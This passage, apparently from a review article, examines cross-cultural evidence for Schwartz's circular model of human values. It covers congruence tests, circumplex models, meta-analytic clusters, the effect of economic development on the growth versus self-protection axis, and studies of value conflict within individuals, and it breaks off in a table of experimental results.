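Here *x* is a value's position on the group's map and *y* its position on the pooled map, and the sums run over all 19 values. Phi is 1 if the two sets of positions are proportional. Schwartz and Cieciuch counted a phi above 0.90 as congruent and one below 0.85 as clearly not congruent.

All 49 groups passed 0.90 on the first dimension, which separates social from personal focus. According to the article's text, 40 passed on the second, which largely separates growth from self-protection, but its country-by-country list marks eight failures instead of nine (Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, the Philippines, South Korea and Turkey). Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the 19 scores into the original ten values, 48 groups passed on the first dimension and 38 on the second.

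A phi above 0.90 shows that two maps have a similar overall layout, but the values can still be in a different order. Suppose 19 values are equally spaced around a perfect circle. If two neighbours change places, phi stays at about 0.99 or higher on both dimensions. If a value at the end of one axis moves a quarter of the way round the circle, phi is still about 0.95 on both. The perfect order therefore describes the pooled map, and the congruence figures do not establish that 40 groups share it.

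Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group with the average of all the groups. The theory does not say how far apart the values should be, so an evenly spaced circle would have been an arbitrary target. Their choice is sensible, but it means that phi measures how typical a group is. A high phi supports the theory only because the average map had the predicted order.

That order is still impressive, because nineteen values can be arranged around a circle in about three quadrillion ways and the translations covered 32 languages. But Schwartz wrote the questionnaire's portraits to express neighbouring motives and revised them several times, which gave it an advantage over a random set of questions. The result shows that people in many countries respond to these portraits as he intended, but it is weaker evidence that any broad set of questions about values would produce the same circle.

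### A closer look at China

The same questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, produced a less regular map in a Chinese study. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 in 2023 and 2024. Openness to change again lay opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, but three of the 19 values were out of place. Dependability (being someone friends and family can trust) appeared between self-enhancement and conservation instead of beside caring, in self-transcendence. Personal and societal security lay close to universalism.

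Wang and colleagues explain these positions by Chinese culture. They argue that in the Confucian tradition being trustworthy is both necessary for success and a social duty, and that people in a collectivist society see their own safety as part of everyone's. They proposed these explanations after seeing the map, and others are possible. The dependability items had an alpha of only 0.55, so their position may be unreliable. Low reliability cannot explain the position of societal security, whose alpha was 0.80. That position looks like a stronger form of a pattern Schwartz and Cieciuch found across all 49 groups, in which societal security also correlated with universalism more than expected.

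In Schwartz and Cieciuch's Chinese sample of 1,201 people, phi was above 0.90 on both dimensions. The displacements may therefore be specific to the new sample, or the earlier sample may have had displacements too small to bring phi below 0.90.

Wang and colleagues also compared age groups with their whole sample. Phi was above 0.90 on both dimensions for every group up to age 30. It fell to 0.85 on the first dimension for people aged 31 to 40 and to 0.89 on the second for those aged 41 to 50. For people aged 51 to 60, it was 0.78 on the first dimension and 0.48 on the second. This group had only 91 people, so chance could move a correlation by 0.1 or more. Nearly six in ten participants whose age and sex were known were between 11 and 17, so a low phi for older adults partly means that their map differs from that of teenagers, which can be true even if it fits Schwartz's circle.

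Earlier Chinese results were also mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, Heim and others found that five of six Chinese samples from the 2012 meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues fitted the circle rather poorly. Heim's team then gave the 21-item questionnaire to 10,652 students at four Chinese universities and found that the circle of ten values did apply. They suspected that the earlier samples had been too small. But a test with ten values could not have detected that dependability was out of place, because it combines dependability and caring into benevolence.

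### The circle as an equation

The stricter test checks whether the sizes of the correlations fit a circle, which an MDS map cannot show because it uses only their ranking. The test assumes a circumplex, a pattern that the psychologist Louis Guttman described in 1954. In a circumplex, the correlation between two variables falls as the angle between them grows, so it is lowest for variables on opposite sides of the circle.

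The six invented values follow such a pattern exactly. Neighbours are 60° apart, and the correlation between any two values is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.2 cos(angle)

The cosine is 0.5 at 60°, −0.5 at 120° and −1 at 180°, which gives correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The constant 0.5 is the part of the correlation that comes from what all the values share, for instance because some people rate everything highly. The 0.2 is how strongly a value's direction affects the correlation. Two different measures of the same point on the circle have an angle of zero between them, so they would correlate at 0.7. The remaining 0.3 of each score's variance comes from random error and anything specific to that score.

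The 0.7 is the score's "communality", the share of its variance that it has in common with the rest of the circle. Real values differ in this respect, and researchers draw a value with a lower communality closer to the centre. The full equation for values *i* and *j* therefore includes a factor *z* for each of them, whose square is its communality:

*r* = *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ [*b*₀ + *b*₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + *b*₂ cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) + …]

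The angles θ show where the values lie on the circle, and the *b* coefficients, which add up to 1, determine how quickly correlations fall with distance. In the example, *z*² is 0.7, *b*₀ is about 0.71, *b*₁ is about 0.29 and the other coefficients are zero. Dividing the lowest correlation, 0.3, by 0.7 gives 0.43, the correlation that opposite points would have if the circle accounted for all the variation in the scores.

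A computer program chooses the angles, communalities and coefficients that reproduce the observed correlations most closely. Guttman distinguished a strict version of the model, with equal angles between neighbours, from a "quasi-circumplex", which allows unequal angles. Since Schwartz does not claim that the values are equally spaced, the quasi-circumplex is the appropriate model.

The usual measure of misfit is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation):

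RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*n* − 1))]

The χ² statistic grows with the number of people, *n*, and with the difference between the observed and reproduced correlations. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of observed quantities minus the number of quantities the program estimated. If χ² is smaller than *df*, the RMSEA is set to zero. Steinmetz and colleagues treated RMSEA values below 0.06 as acceptable.

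Because the program estimates the angles from the data, a low RMSEA shows only that some circle fits. The values could still be in the wrong order around it, so researchers have to compare the estimated angles with Schwartz's model separately.

### Early tests with statistical models

Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) carried out the first formal test in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*. They specified in advance how the correlations between the ten values should be arranged and measured how far the data departed from this pattern. They used two sets of 23 samples, which together covered 10,857 people in 27 countries. Both sets supported the ten values and a modified quasi-circumplex. Steinmetz and colleagues object that Schwartz and Boehnke combined the samples and so could not see whether the circle failed in some of them.

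Two studies with data from only one or two countries were less favourable to the circle. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues, 2007) analysed French and Swiss respondents' answers to the older Schwartz Value Survey. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) seemed to confirm the circle, but statistical models gave it little support, mainly because some values correlated too strongly to be separated in the models.

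In *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005) compared multidimensional scaling (MDS), factor analysis of raw scores and factor analysis of centred scores in a representative sample of 1,896 Germans. The ten values fitted on a flat map with each method, but their arrangement differed, and none confirmed the predicted circle. The researchers did find broader dimensions that others could use in place of the ten values.

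### Eight kinds of correlation pattern

Steinmetz and colleagues tried to gather all the available evidence. They found 392 suitable studies, but only 42 had printed the correlations between the ten values, so they asked 230 authors for the rest, and 60 sent data. With the European Social Survey added, they had 318 correlation matrices (tables like the one above, but for ten values) from 65 countries and 251,239 people.

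The correlation matrices differed so much that a single average would have been misleading. The features that Steinmetz and colleagues recorded, such as the questionnaire and the respondents' ages, typically explained about 30% of the differences between matrices in any one correlation. The researchers therefore used a program to sort the matrices into eight clusters by the similarity of their correlations, without regard to country, and then fitted a quasi-circumplex to each cluster.

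| Cluster | Largest sources of data | Matrices | People | RMSEA | Match with Schwartz's model | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nordic countries, mostly students | 36 | 11,152 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| B | Eastern Europe, 95% European Social Survey | 43 | 74,136 | 0.080 | Very bad | 0.11 |
| C | Many regions, including most African samples | 36 | 20,220 | 0.092 | Very bad | 0.32 |
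| D | Latin Europe, Latin America and German-speaking countries, mostly students | 47 | 18,615 | 0.046 | Very good | −0.11 |
| E | Europe, outside the European Social Survey | 35 | 19,399 | 0.094 | Good | −0.03 |
| F | German-speaking and Nordic countries, 82% European Social Survey | 50 | 86,337 | 0.057 | Good | −0.20 |
| G | Latin Europe and English-speaking countries | 54 | 17,077 | 0.000 | Good | 0.04 |
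| H | English-speaking countries and Latin America, 60% Schwartz Value Survey | 17 | 4,743 | 0.038 | Bad | 0.62 |

Clusters D, F and G, which contain 151 of the 318 matrices, fit the theory on both counts, with only small deviations. In F and G, for example, self-direction lies between hedonism and stimulation instead of beyond stimulation, but the three values are so close together that their order is uncertain.

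The boundary between good and bad fit is less sharp than it looks in the table. The published RMSEA figures match the formula only if *n* is the average number of people per matrix (396 in cluster D) rather than the total (18,615). With the totals, RMSEA would be about 0.068 for D, 0.062 for F and 0.049 for G, so D and F would narrowly miss the cut-off of 0.06. All three would still fit better than B, C and E, at about 0.08 to 0.10.

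The circle clearly fails in clusters B and C. In both, the values form two groups, one combining openness to change with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence. Schwartz's circle also divides values by personal and social focus, but it separates the two higher-order values within each group, and that separation largely disappears in these clusters.

Small samples cannot explain the failure in cluster B, which averages more than 1,700 people per matrix. Careless or inconsistent fieldwork cannot easily explain it either, because almost all the data come from the European Social Survey, which follows a standard procedure. (One sentence in the article describes the cluster as data from outside that survey, but its tables and the cluster's name contradict this.) The correlations in B were also among the most similar from one matrix to the next. The pattern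 is not found throughout Eastern Europe, since samples from the region also make up about a quarter of cluster E, where the values are nearly in the right order.

A low RMSEA does not guarantee that the values are arranged as the theory predicts. In Cluster H, a circle reproduces the correlations well, but all ten values fall in one half of it, and power and security are in the wrong places. Even values at opposite points on the circle would correlate at 0.62. People in these samples seem to differ mainly in how highly they rate all the values. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect a response style and think the older survey may contribute to it, perhaps in combination with the use of students.

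Cluster A is the opposite extreme. Of its 45 correlations, 27 are negative, and the lowest is −1.00. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the −1.00 to the many negative correlations. The program also could not invert the matrix, so they had to use another estimation method, which provides no measure of fit. A likely reason for both problems is that some of the original researchers had centred their scores, which lowers the correlations and leaves a matrix with no inverse.

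The range from −1.00 to 0.62 is therefore a poor measure of how strongly values oppose each other in different populations. Rating habits and centring can change the lowest correlation a lot without changing the order of the values. Among the clusters that fit well, the lowest correlation ranges only from −0.20 to 0.04. In those populations, people who care a lot about one value are on average about as likely as others, or slightly less likely, to care about its opposite.

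### Why the verdicts differ

Schwartz and Cieciuch describe their questionnaire as sound and say it reproduces the circle in almost all cultural groups, but Steinmetz and colleagues found a good fit in only three of eight clusters. Part of the difference comes from how each team calculated its scores. Schwartz and Cieciuch centred theirs before mapping them. Steinmetz and colleagues used ordinary sum scores, which still include each person's overall rating level, except for any scores they received already centred.

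Centring would probably help in cluster H, where that overall level seems to hide the differences between values. It is less likely to help in cluster B, where the values already divide clearly into two groups, because subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores does not create new distinctions within each group. The study by Hinz and colleagues also suggests that centring is not the whole explanation, because the predicted circle did not appear in the German data with either kind of score.

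The two teams also used different standards. A map supports the theory if neighbouring values correlate more strongly than distant ones. The equation has to reproduce the size of all 45 correlations, and with large samples even small errors count. In Cluster E, for example, only security is out of order, but the RMSEA is 0.094. Maps also make it harder to see when people barely distinguish two values. If power and achievement correlate almost perfectly, a map shows them as two points side by side, which looks like support for the theory, while a factor model treats them as one value measured twice. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that maps repeatedly confirmed the theory, but that the first factor analyses of the European data could hardly distinguish some of the ten values.

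If values form a continuum, neighbours on Schwartz's circle should overlap, so a model's failure to separate power from achievement does not refute the circle. The overlap is, however, evidence against treating the ten scores as measures of ten distinct values.

Pooling also favours the theory. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the perfect order in an average of 49 groups, but averaging hides local deviations, as it did in Schwartz's early samples. Steinmetz and colleagues instead grouped matrices with similar correlations, which preserved deviations that many samples share. Their approach is better for finding where the circle fails, but it is a poor guide to how often it fails in the world, because the number of matrices in each cluster depends on where researchers happened to collect data and which of them replied to requests for it.

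Finally, the questionnaires differ. The meta-analysis covers studies that predate the PVQ-RR, many of which measured most values with only two items. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite Fischer's analysis of 53 samples of teachers who answered the Schwartz Value Survey. Like them, Fischer compared each sample with the average map. The mean congruence was only 0.525, compared with 0.953 for ten values measured with the PVQ-RR. The samples also differed, so the questionnaire may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large suggests that some failures in the older data reflect poor measurement. Researchers will also have to test the circle again with the European Social Survey's revised scale, which *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025) describes.

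Some failures remain even with better measurement, and they resemble the earlier ones. In the 49-group study, the division between social and personal focus held in every group, while the division between growth and self-protection was irregular in eight or nine. In clusters B and C of the meta-analysis, the division between social and personal focus was almost the only part of the circle that still appeared. The two teams used different data, scores and standards of fit, but both found the division between growth and self-protection to be the weaker one.

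## Where the oppositions weaken

The division between growth and self-protection is weakest in poorer countries, where people differ mainly in how much they favor social over personal values. In richer countries, people also differ on growth versus self-protection, so two people who both care about others can still disagree over whether tolerance or obedience comes first. The change is large enough to reverse some correlations. According to Rudnev, people in France who prioritize openness to change tend to give less weight to self-enhancement, while those in Slovakia tend to give it much more.

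### From circle to ellipse

Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, tested whether samples depart from the average value map only by chance. They used the Schwartz Value Survey in 38 countries, with one sample of students and one of teachers in each. The average map fitted the theory very well. Chance explained some of the departures from it, but not all. Student samples were closer to the average map than teacher samples, and Western samples were closer than non-Western ones.

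The remaining departures from the average map were larger in less developed countries, with a standardized coefficient for development of −0.88 after controlling for the type of sample. In these countries, growth and self-protection items lay nearer the centre of the map, which flattened the circle into an ellipse.

A map shows only which correlations are higher than others, so Fontaine and colleagues also calculated the correlation between growth and self-protection values within each sample. They used the average of 11 centred growth items (such as being broad-minded) and the average of 15 centred self-protection items (such as preserving one's public image). The correlations ranged from −0.7 to −0.2 and were more strongly negative in more developed countries.

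Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The structural organization of human values*, found the same pattern in the general population, using 71 representative samples from 32 countries in the first three rounds of the European Social Survey. The mapping program started with every portrait in the place the theory predicts, a procedure Bilsky and Janik (2008) had described in a working paper with the same title. When several arrangements fit the correlations about equally well, this method favours the one closest to Schwartz's circle.

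Even so, less developed countries showed more deviations (the number of deviations correlated at −0.65 with development). Bilsky and colleagues also averaged five centred growth items and, separately, seven centred self-protection items. Within countries, the two averages correlated at between −0.7 and −0.4, and the correlation was more strongly negative in more developed countries (r = −0.85 with development).

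Centring alone would produce some of this opposition. The formula given earlier for groups of questions gives a baseline of about −0.40 for averages of five and seven questions out of 21, and about −0.31 for averages of 11 and 15 out of 55. So at the weak end of both ranges, growth and self-protection were no more opposed than two arbitrary sets of questions would be.

### Splitting the answers into three parts

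Bilsky and colleagues concluded that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, thought "somewhat" too mild for correlations of this size. To avoid distortion from centring, they also estimated how much of the variation in people's raw answers comes from each division of the circle.

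Their data came from the first four rounds of the European Social Survey (2002–2008), which gave them 98 samples from 33 countries. They modelled each person's answer to portrait *i* as

answer = *A* + *g*ᵢ*G* + *s*ᵢ*S* + remainder

Here *A* is the person's acquiescence, which affects all 21 answers equally. *G* is the person's position between self-protection and growth, and *S* is their position between personal and social focus. The weights *g* and *s* place each portrait on a circle of radius 1. For example, the portrait of someone who makes their own decisions has a *g* of 0.92 and an *s* of −0.39, so it expresses growth and, less strongly, a personal focus. The portrait of someone who always follows rules has a *g* of −0.74 and an *s* of 0.67.

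Strack and Dobewall took these weights from a factor analysis of centred answers pooled across Europe and used the same weights for every sample. They then estimated the variance of *A*, *G* and *S* from each sample's raw correlations.

| Source of variation | Average share | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 19% | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) | −0.60 |
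| Social against personal focus | 19% | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) | −0.17 |
| Growth against self-protection | 11% | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) | 0.69 |

The development index combined national income per person, insecure employment, women's share of seats in parliament, broadband subscriptions and the number of research jobs. Turkey in 2004 had the lowest score and Sweden in 2008 the highest. When Strack and Dobewall compared only samples from the same round, the index's correlation with the growth axis rose to 0.76.

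In nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, the growth axis accounted for less than 5% of the variance. By a common rule of thumb, an axis counts as a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than one portrait's share, which is 4.8% with 21 portraits, so this axis was too small to count. Strack and Dobewall concluded that the conflict between social and personal focus is universal but the conflict between growth and self-protection is not.

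This conclusion is a little too strong because the weights are fixed. The 2% figure means that Turkish respondents differ very little along the axis that describes Europeans in general. They might still differ along some other second axis, for instance because they understand certain portraits differently, and the model could not detect it.

The share of the growth axis correlated even more strongly (0.82) with how far the average respondent leaned towards growth. Once Strack and Dobewall accounted for this average, the development index explained only another 0.6% of the variance. People in less developed countries therefore lean towards self-protection on average and also differ less in how far they lean. However, the share and the average come from the same answers, and an average close to the end of a scale can reduce the differences between people.

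### The correlations between the higher-order values

Bilsky, Fontaine and their colleagues measured the contrast between two halves of the circle. In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz instead calculated the correlation between every pair of the four higher-order values. Their data came from six rounds of the European Social Survey, two waves of the World Values Survey, and teachers and students who answered the Schwartz Value Survey. The 376 samples covered 466,047 people in 104 countries. The researchers centred everyone's answers, calculated the correlations within each sample and averaged them.

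The table's last column gives their coefficients for national income, after allowing for schooling. A positive coefficient means the correlation is higher (or less negative) in richer countries.

| Pair | Place on the circle | Average correlation | Range across samples | Coefficient for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 | 0.00 |
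| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | Neighbours (growth) | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the next row) | 0.11 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours (self-protection) | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the row above) | 0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Neighbours (personal focus) | 0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.06 |
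| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours (social focus) | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 | −0.12 |

Openness to change and self-transcendence are neighbours on the circle, yet they correlate at −0.41. The centring baseline for four scores is −0.33, and the six averages in the table have a mean of −0.32, so these two growth values are only slightly more opposed than an arbitrary pair, although Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz describe them as consistently incongruent. Openness and conservation are far more opposed, at −0.73, and the two pairs that share a focus are about 0.4 above the baseline.

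In the European Social Survey, the baseline correlation between openness and self-transcendence is about −0.35, because the scores combine different numbers of portraits. The correlation in the first round was slightly above this, at −0.32. It fell to between −0.38 and −0.45 in later rounds, which added poorer countries such as Ukraine, Turkey and Bulgaria.

When Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, but their ranking was similar. The finding that openness correlates more positively with self-enhancement than with self-transcendence therefore does not depend on centring.

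Simple algebra shows why income changes some of these correlations and not others. Suppose the growth axis accounts for a share *x* of the variance in each higher-order value and the social–personal axis for a share *y*. Opposite values differ on both axes, which contributes −(*x* + *y*) to their correlation. Openness and self-transcendence are on the same side of the growth axis but on opposite sides of the social–personal axis, which contributes *x* − *y*. The reverse is true of openness and self-enhancement, which contributes *y* − *x*. Centring then lowers every correlation by a third of the share of variance that neither axis explains.

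The averages in the table roughly fit an *x* of 0.13 and a *y* of 0.38. The social–personal axis would then account for about three times as much variance as the growth axis. If *x* rises in richer countries and *y* falls by the same amount, the correlations between neighbours change, but the correlations between opposites do not, because those depend only on the sum of *x* and *y*.

In richer countries, openness is less negatively correlated with self-transcendence and less positively correlated with self-enhancement. The correlations between opposite values hardly change with income, although Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz had predicted that these values would also be more independent in richer countries. Income alone accounted for up to 40% of the differences between samples in a correlation, compared with at most 13% for schooling and less than 9% for income inequality.

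These differences can mislead researchers who compare the effects of values across countries. An earlier study by Davidov and others found that self-transcendence predicts support for immigration more strongly in richer countries than in poorer ones. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz suggest that this is because people in poorer countries who score high on self-transcendence also tend to score low on openness, which probably makes them less favourable to immigration. The earlier study did not include openness, so the two influences partly cancelled out in its results.

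### Self-direction and conformity, universalism and power

The broad oppositions look secure. Openness correlated negatively with conservation, and self-transcendence with self-enhancement, in all 376 samples. However, the weakest correlation for the second pair (−0.26) is about what centring alone would produce.

Self-direction does not necessarily oppose conformity equally strongly everywhere. Openness to change also includes stimulation and hedonism, which lie closer to the personal end of the circle. Self-direction lies closer to the growth end, so its opposition to conformity depends more on the growth axis.

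In the European answers, universalism and power differ in focus as well as along the growth axis. Caring for nature lies well towards the social end and being rich well towards the personal end. Their opposition therefore depends less on the growth axis than it would in Bilsky and Janik's starting layout, which gives the values evenly spaced wedges. That layout places universalism near the growth end and power exactly at the self-protection end, so if it were accurate, losing the growth axis would nearly eliminate the opposition.

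Strack and Dobewall's weights allow a rough estimate of how much each opposition would weaken. The estimates below are average correlations between single portraits, leaving acquiescence aside. They treat the published percentages as the variances of *G* and *S*, and keep the social–personal axis at its European average of 19%.

| Pair | Growth axis at 22%, as in Austria | Growth axis at 2%, as in Turkey |
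|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and conformity | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Universalism and power | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Stimulation and conformity | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Self-direction and universalism | 0.03 | −0.07 |

Random error keeps correlations between single portraits low, so the comparison between columns matters more than the individual figures. Both oppositions described at the start weaken by about half, while the opposition between stimulation and conformity weakens by less than a third. Openness can therefore remain firmly opposed to conservation in a country where independence and obedience are only weakly opposed.

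Where the growth axis is missing, self-direction and universalism change from very slightly compatible to slightly opposed. People who want to decide things for themselves are then a little less likely than others to put equality and tolerance first. Self-direction groups with ambition and pleasure, while universalism groups with tradition and obedience.

Turkey in 2008 also had a small social–personal axis (10%) and high acquiescence (32%). With all three figures in the model, raw answers about self-direction and conformity would correlate at about +0.27, compared with about +0.05 in an average European sample. The two values would show only a faint opposition, and only in relative priorities.

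### Needs, response habits or norms

Economic development brings higher incomes, longer schooling, more people who are used to filling in forms, and often new social norms. Any of these could explain why the growth axis appears.

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz favour an explanation based on needs. Drawing on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, they argue that people concentrate on safety and survival until these are reasonably assured. In a poor country few people can put growth first, so people differ little in whether they do. As the country becomes richer, more people can, but not all of them do, so people differ more.

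A study of European value profiles by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt fits this account. They sorted respondents into five groups. Four groups, with about 80% of respondents, lay along the line between social and personal focus. The fifth gave high priority to both openness and self-transcendence. It was much more common in richer countries, and some poorer ones had no respondents in it.

People in hardship may also attach a different meaning to growth values. Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia (2011), in *Does Social Context Affect Value Structures?*, studied 13,414 doctors in every Brazilian state, using a different values questionnaire. Strack and Dobewall cite their suggestion that people with few resources judge such values by their practical use. For example, someone with a polluted well may care about nature for the sake of their own health, which makes protecting nature a matter of security.

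A second explanation is that respondents with little experience of questionnaires may distinguish less between the items. Fontaine and colleagues and Bilsky and colleagues both considered this, and some of Strack and Dobewall's results seem to support it. Samples with more acquiescence tended to have a smaller growth axis (a correlation of −0.71). Strack and Dobewall also calculated where someone who gave the same answer to every question would appear on their map, and the position was close to that of the average respondent in Israel, Latvia and Turkey.

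But acquiescence, the habit of giving similar answers to everything, should weaken both axes, and it was almost unrelated to the size of the social–personal axis. Slovakia is the clearest case. In 2008 its respondents differed more along the social–personal axis than those in any other sample, so they could plainly tell the portraits apart, yet the growth axis accounted for less than 5% of the variance. Turkey is the exception. It had the most acquiescence and the smallest share of the variance for both axes, so response habits may well be part of the reason there.

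Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz found that among countries with similar incomes, those with more schooling had a more dominant social–personal axis. If inexperience with questionnaires hid the growth axis, more schooling should have made the growth axis stronger instead, because it should make people better at answering questionnaires. The researchers advise caution because richer countries also tend to have more schooling, which makes the effects of income and schooling hard to separate.

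Among Brazilian doctors, Fischer and colleagues found that the stability of the value structure varied with social and economic conditions, and that the dimension most like growth against self-protection was the less stable of their two. Differences in schooling can hardly explain this, since all the doctors had a long education. Local living conditions can, although chance differences between samples also had a strong effect.

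The agreement between different questionnaires is further evidence against a fault in measurement. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz found much the same pattern of correlations using abstract values, the 21 portraits and the ten short portraits of the World Values Survey. They consider it very unlikely that the same error would recur in all three. The two sets of portraits share much of their wording, so the agreement between portraits and abstract values is the more important evidence.

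Steinmetz and colleagues propose a third explanation, that social norms can tie values together. If a country's customs include care for outsiders, people who value tradition will also tend to value universalism. If innovation and change are celebrated in public life, universalism may become linked to openness instead. They suggest that people in the two clusters where they found the circle failed may differ mainly in how modern or traditional they are.

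The schooling result counts against response habits as an explanation and is easier to explain with norms. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz suggest that schools everywhere use moral lessons and role models to teach children to weigh their own interests against those of others. More years in school would then strengthen the opposition between social and personal values. This is a guess they made after seeing the result, but it explains the direction of the effect.

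If needs are decisive, countries with similar incomes should have similar value structures, but if norms are decisive, countries with different traditions should differ even when they are equally rich. Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, compared the average priorities of countries. In Europe, countries that put more weight on openness put less on self-enhancement (a correlation of −0.56), while in Asia and North Africa, countries that put more weight on openness also put more on self-enhancement (0.77). The stage of economic development explained only part of this contrast, and Korotayev and colleagues attribute much of the rest to differences between civilizations.

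However, their correlations compare countries, while the value circle concerns people within a country. Two values can rise together across countries even if people within each country who favour one tend to neglect the other. The finding makes it more plausible that norms matter but does not show that they shape the correlations within countries.

The best evidence on those correlations favours living conditions over response habits as the explanation. Norms may also play a part, because income accounts for less than half of the differences between samples. All of this evidence comes from comparing places at different levels of wealth. Many of Europe's poorer countries also share a communist past, as Strack and Dobewall point out, so the effects of low income and of that history are hard to separate there. Surveys that followed one country as it grew richer, and measured its norms along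 the way, would test these explanations more directly.

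## Conflict between values inside one person

Correlations between value priorities compare people with one another, so they are limited evidence of conflict within any one person. Openness to change and conservation correlate at −0.73 on average after centring, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about 12% of people are still above average on both. Many of those who put openness first may never have cared about tradition, and so feel no conflict between the two.

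Researchers have therefore studied value conflict within individuals by mapping each person's profile of ratings, asking people which values seem alike, trying to change one value to see what happens to the others, and recording what matters to people during the day.

### A map with people on it

The unfolding model, which Borg and Bardi used to study people's average ratings, places each person as a point on the same map as the values. The closer a value is to that point, the higher the model predicts the person will rate it. A computer program moves the points until the distances match everyone's ratings as well as possible. The model does not assume that the values form a circle.

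Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1, and a woman's point is halfway between the centre and self-direction. Her point is 0.5 from self-direction, about 1.1 from values a quarter of the way round, and 1.5 from conformity if it lies exactly opposite. The model therefore predicts that her ratings fall from each value to the next in both directions around the circle from self-direction.

No point on this map is close to both self-direction and conformity. The best compromise is the centre, but it is equally far from all the values, so the model would predict the same rating for each. Someone who rates self-direction and conformity at 6 and everything else at 3 fits badly wherever the program puts them. Unfolding therefore tests whether the map fits each individual, whereas a map of correlations can look perfect even if a minority of respondents don't fit it.

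The two kinds of map are related. Suppose that ratings fall with the square of the distance, that the values are evenly spaced, and that people are scattered equally in all directions. After centring, the correlation between two values across people is then exactly the cosine of the angle between them. So if every individual's ratings follow the circle, the circle must also appear in the correlations. But it can appear there even when some individuals' ratings do not follow it, because a correlation describes only a general tendency across people.

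Two teams have looked for Schwartz's circle of values within individuals, as *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found it in Britain, the United States and Iran, using both the Schwartz Value Survey and the newer Portrait Values Questionnaire, and it fitted most people's answers well. Gollan and Witte found it in 17 European countries.

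A good fit means that a person's high ratings cluster on one side of the circle. Correlations alone could not establish this about an individual. But the fit describes a person's priorities at only one point in time, so it cannot distinguish someone who gave up obedience for independence from someone who never wanted to be obedient.

### How people arrange values themselves

People might also give similar ratings to values that are worded similarly, such as "social order" and "national security." The circle would then reflect vocabulary more than motivation. To find out how people understand the values, Coelho and colleagues asked 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil to compare their meanings, without asking how important the values were.

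In the first of seven studies, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 values on a slider from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("extremely similar"). The researchers averaged the ratings and mapped the values with multidimensional scaling (MDS). The map's misfit was 0.14, well below the 0.24 they took as the limit for 16 points. In other studies, participants sorted values into piles or arranged them on a surface. The resulting maps broadly resembled Schwartz's circle, including when the researchers analyzed each participant separately.

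People therefore see independence and obedience as far apart in meaning, but two values can differ in meaning without competing. Similarity of meaning also does not fully explain the circle. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, in which participants tended to give closer importance ratings to values they saw as more similar. The correlation between similarity and the gap in ratings was only −0.26, so similarity accounted for about 7% of the variation in those gaps.

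Coelho and colleagues suggest why a person can see two values as similar and still feel a conflict between them. For example, a doctor who earns money by saving lives may come to think of wealth and helpfulness as similar, yet still recognize a conflict when a beggar asks for some of the money.

Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio also measured how quickly people rated values, and Coelho and colleagues list response times among the methods that have reproduced the circle. Response speed is hard to fake and does not depend on how people use a rating scale, but it probably reflects how closely two values are linked in memory. Opposites can be closely linked too, as "hot" is to "cold", so response times are weak evidence that caring about one value makes the other less attractive.

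### Raising one value to see what falls

An experiment can show more, because researchers choose which value to change. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments with students at Cardiff University. In the first, 175 students ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order type. Most then saw a ranking that they believed was the average for their fellow students, but the researchers had invented it and put all four values of one type at the top. These participants compared the ranking with their own, read an explanation of what it showed about Cardiff students, and wrote an explanation themselves. A control group memorized terms from a text about memory.

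Finally, everyone ranked a different set of 16 values, so they could not simply copy the order they had seen. If the invented ranking had promoted loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace, the second list contained forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness instead. The table shows how many places each type of value rose or fell on average, after the researchers excluded nine suspicious participants.

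| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
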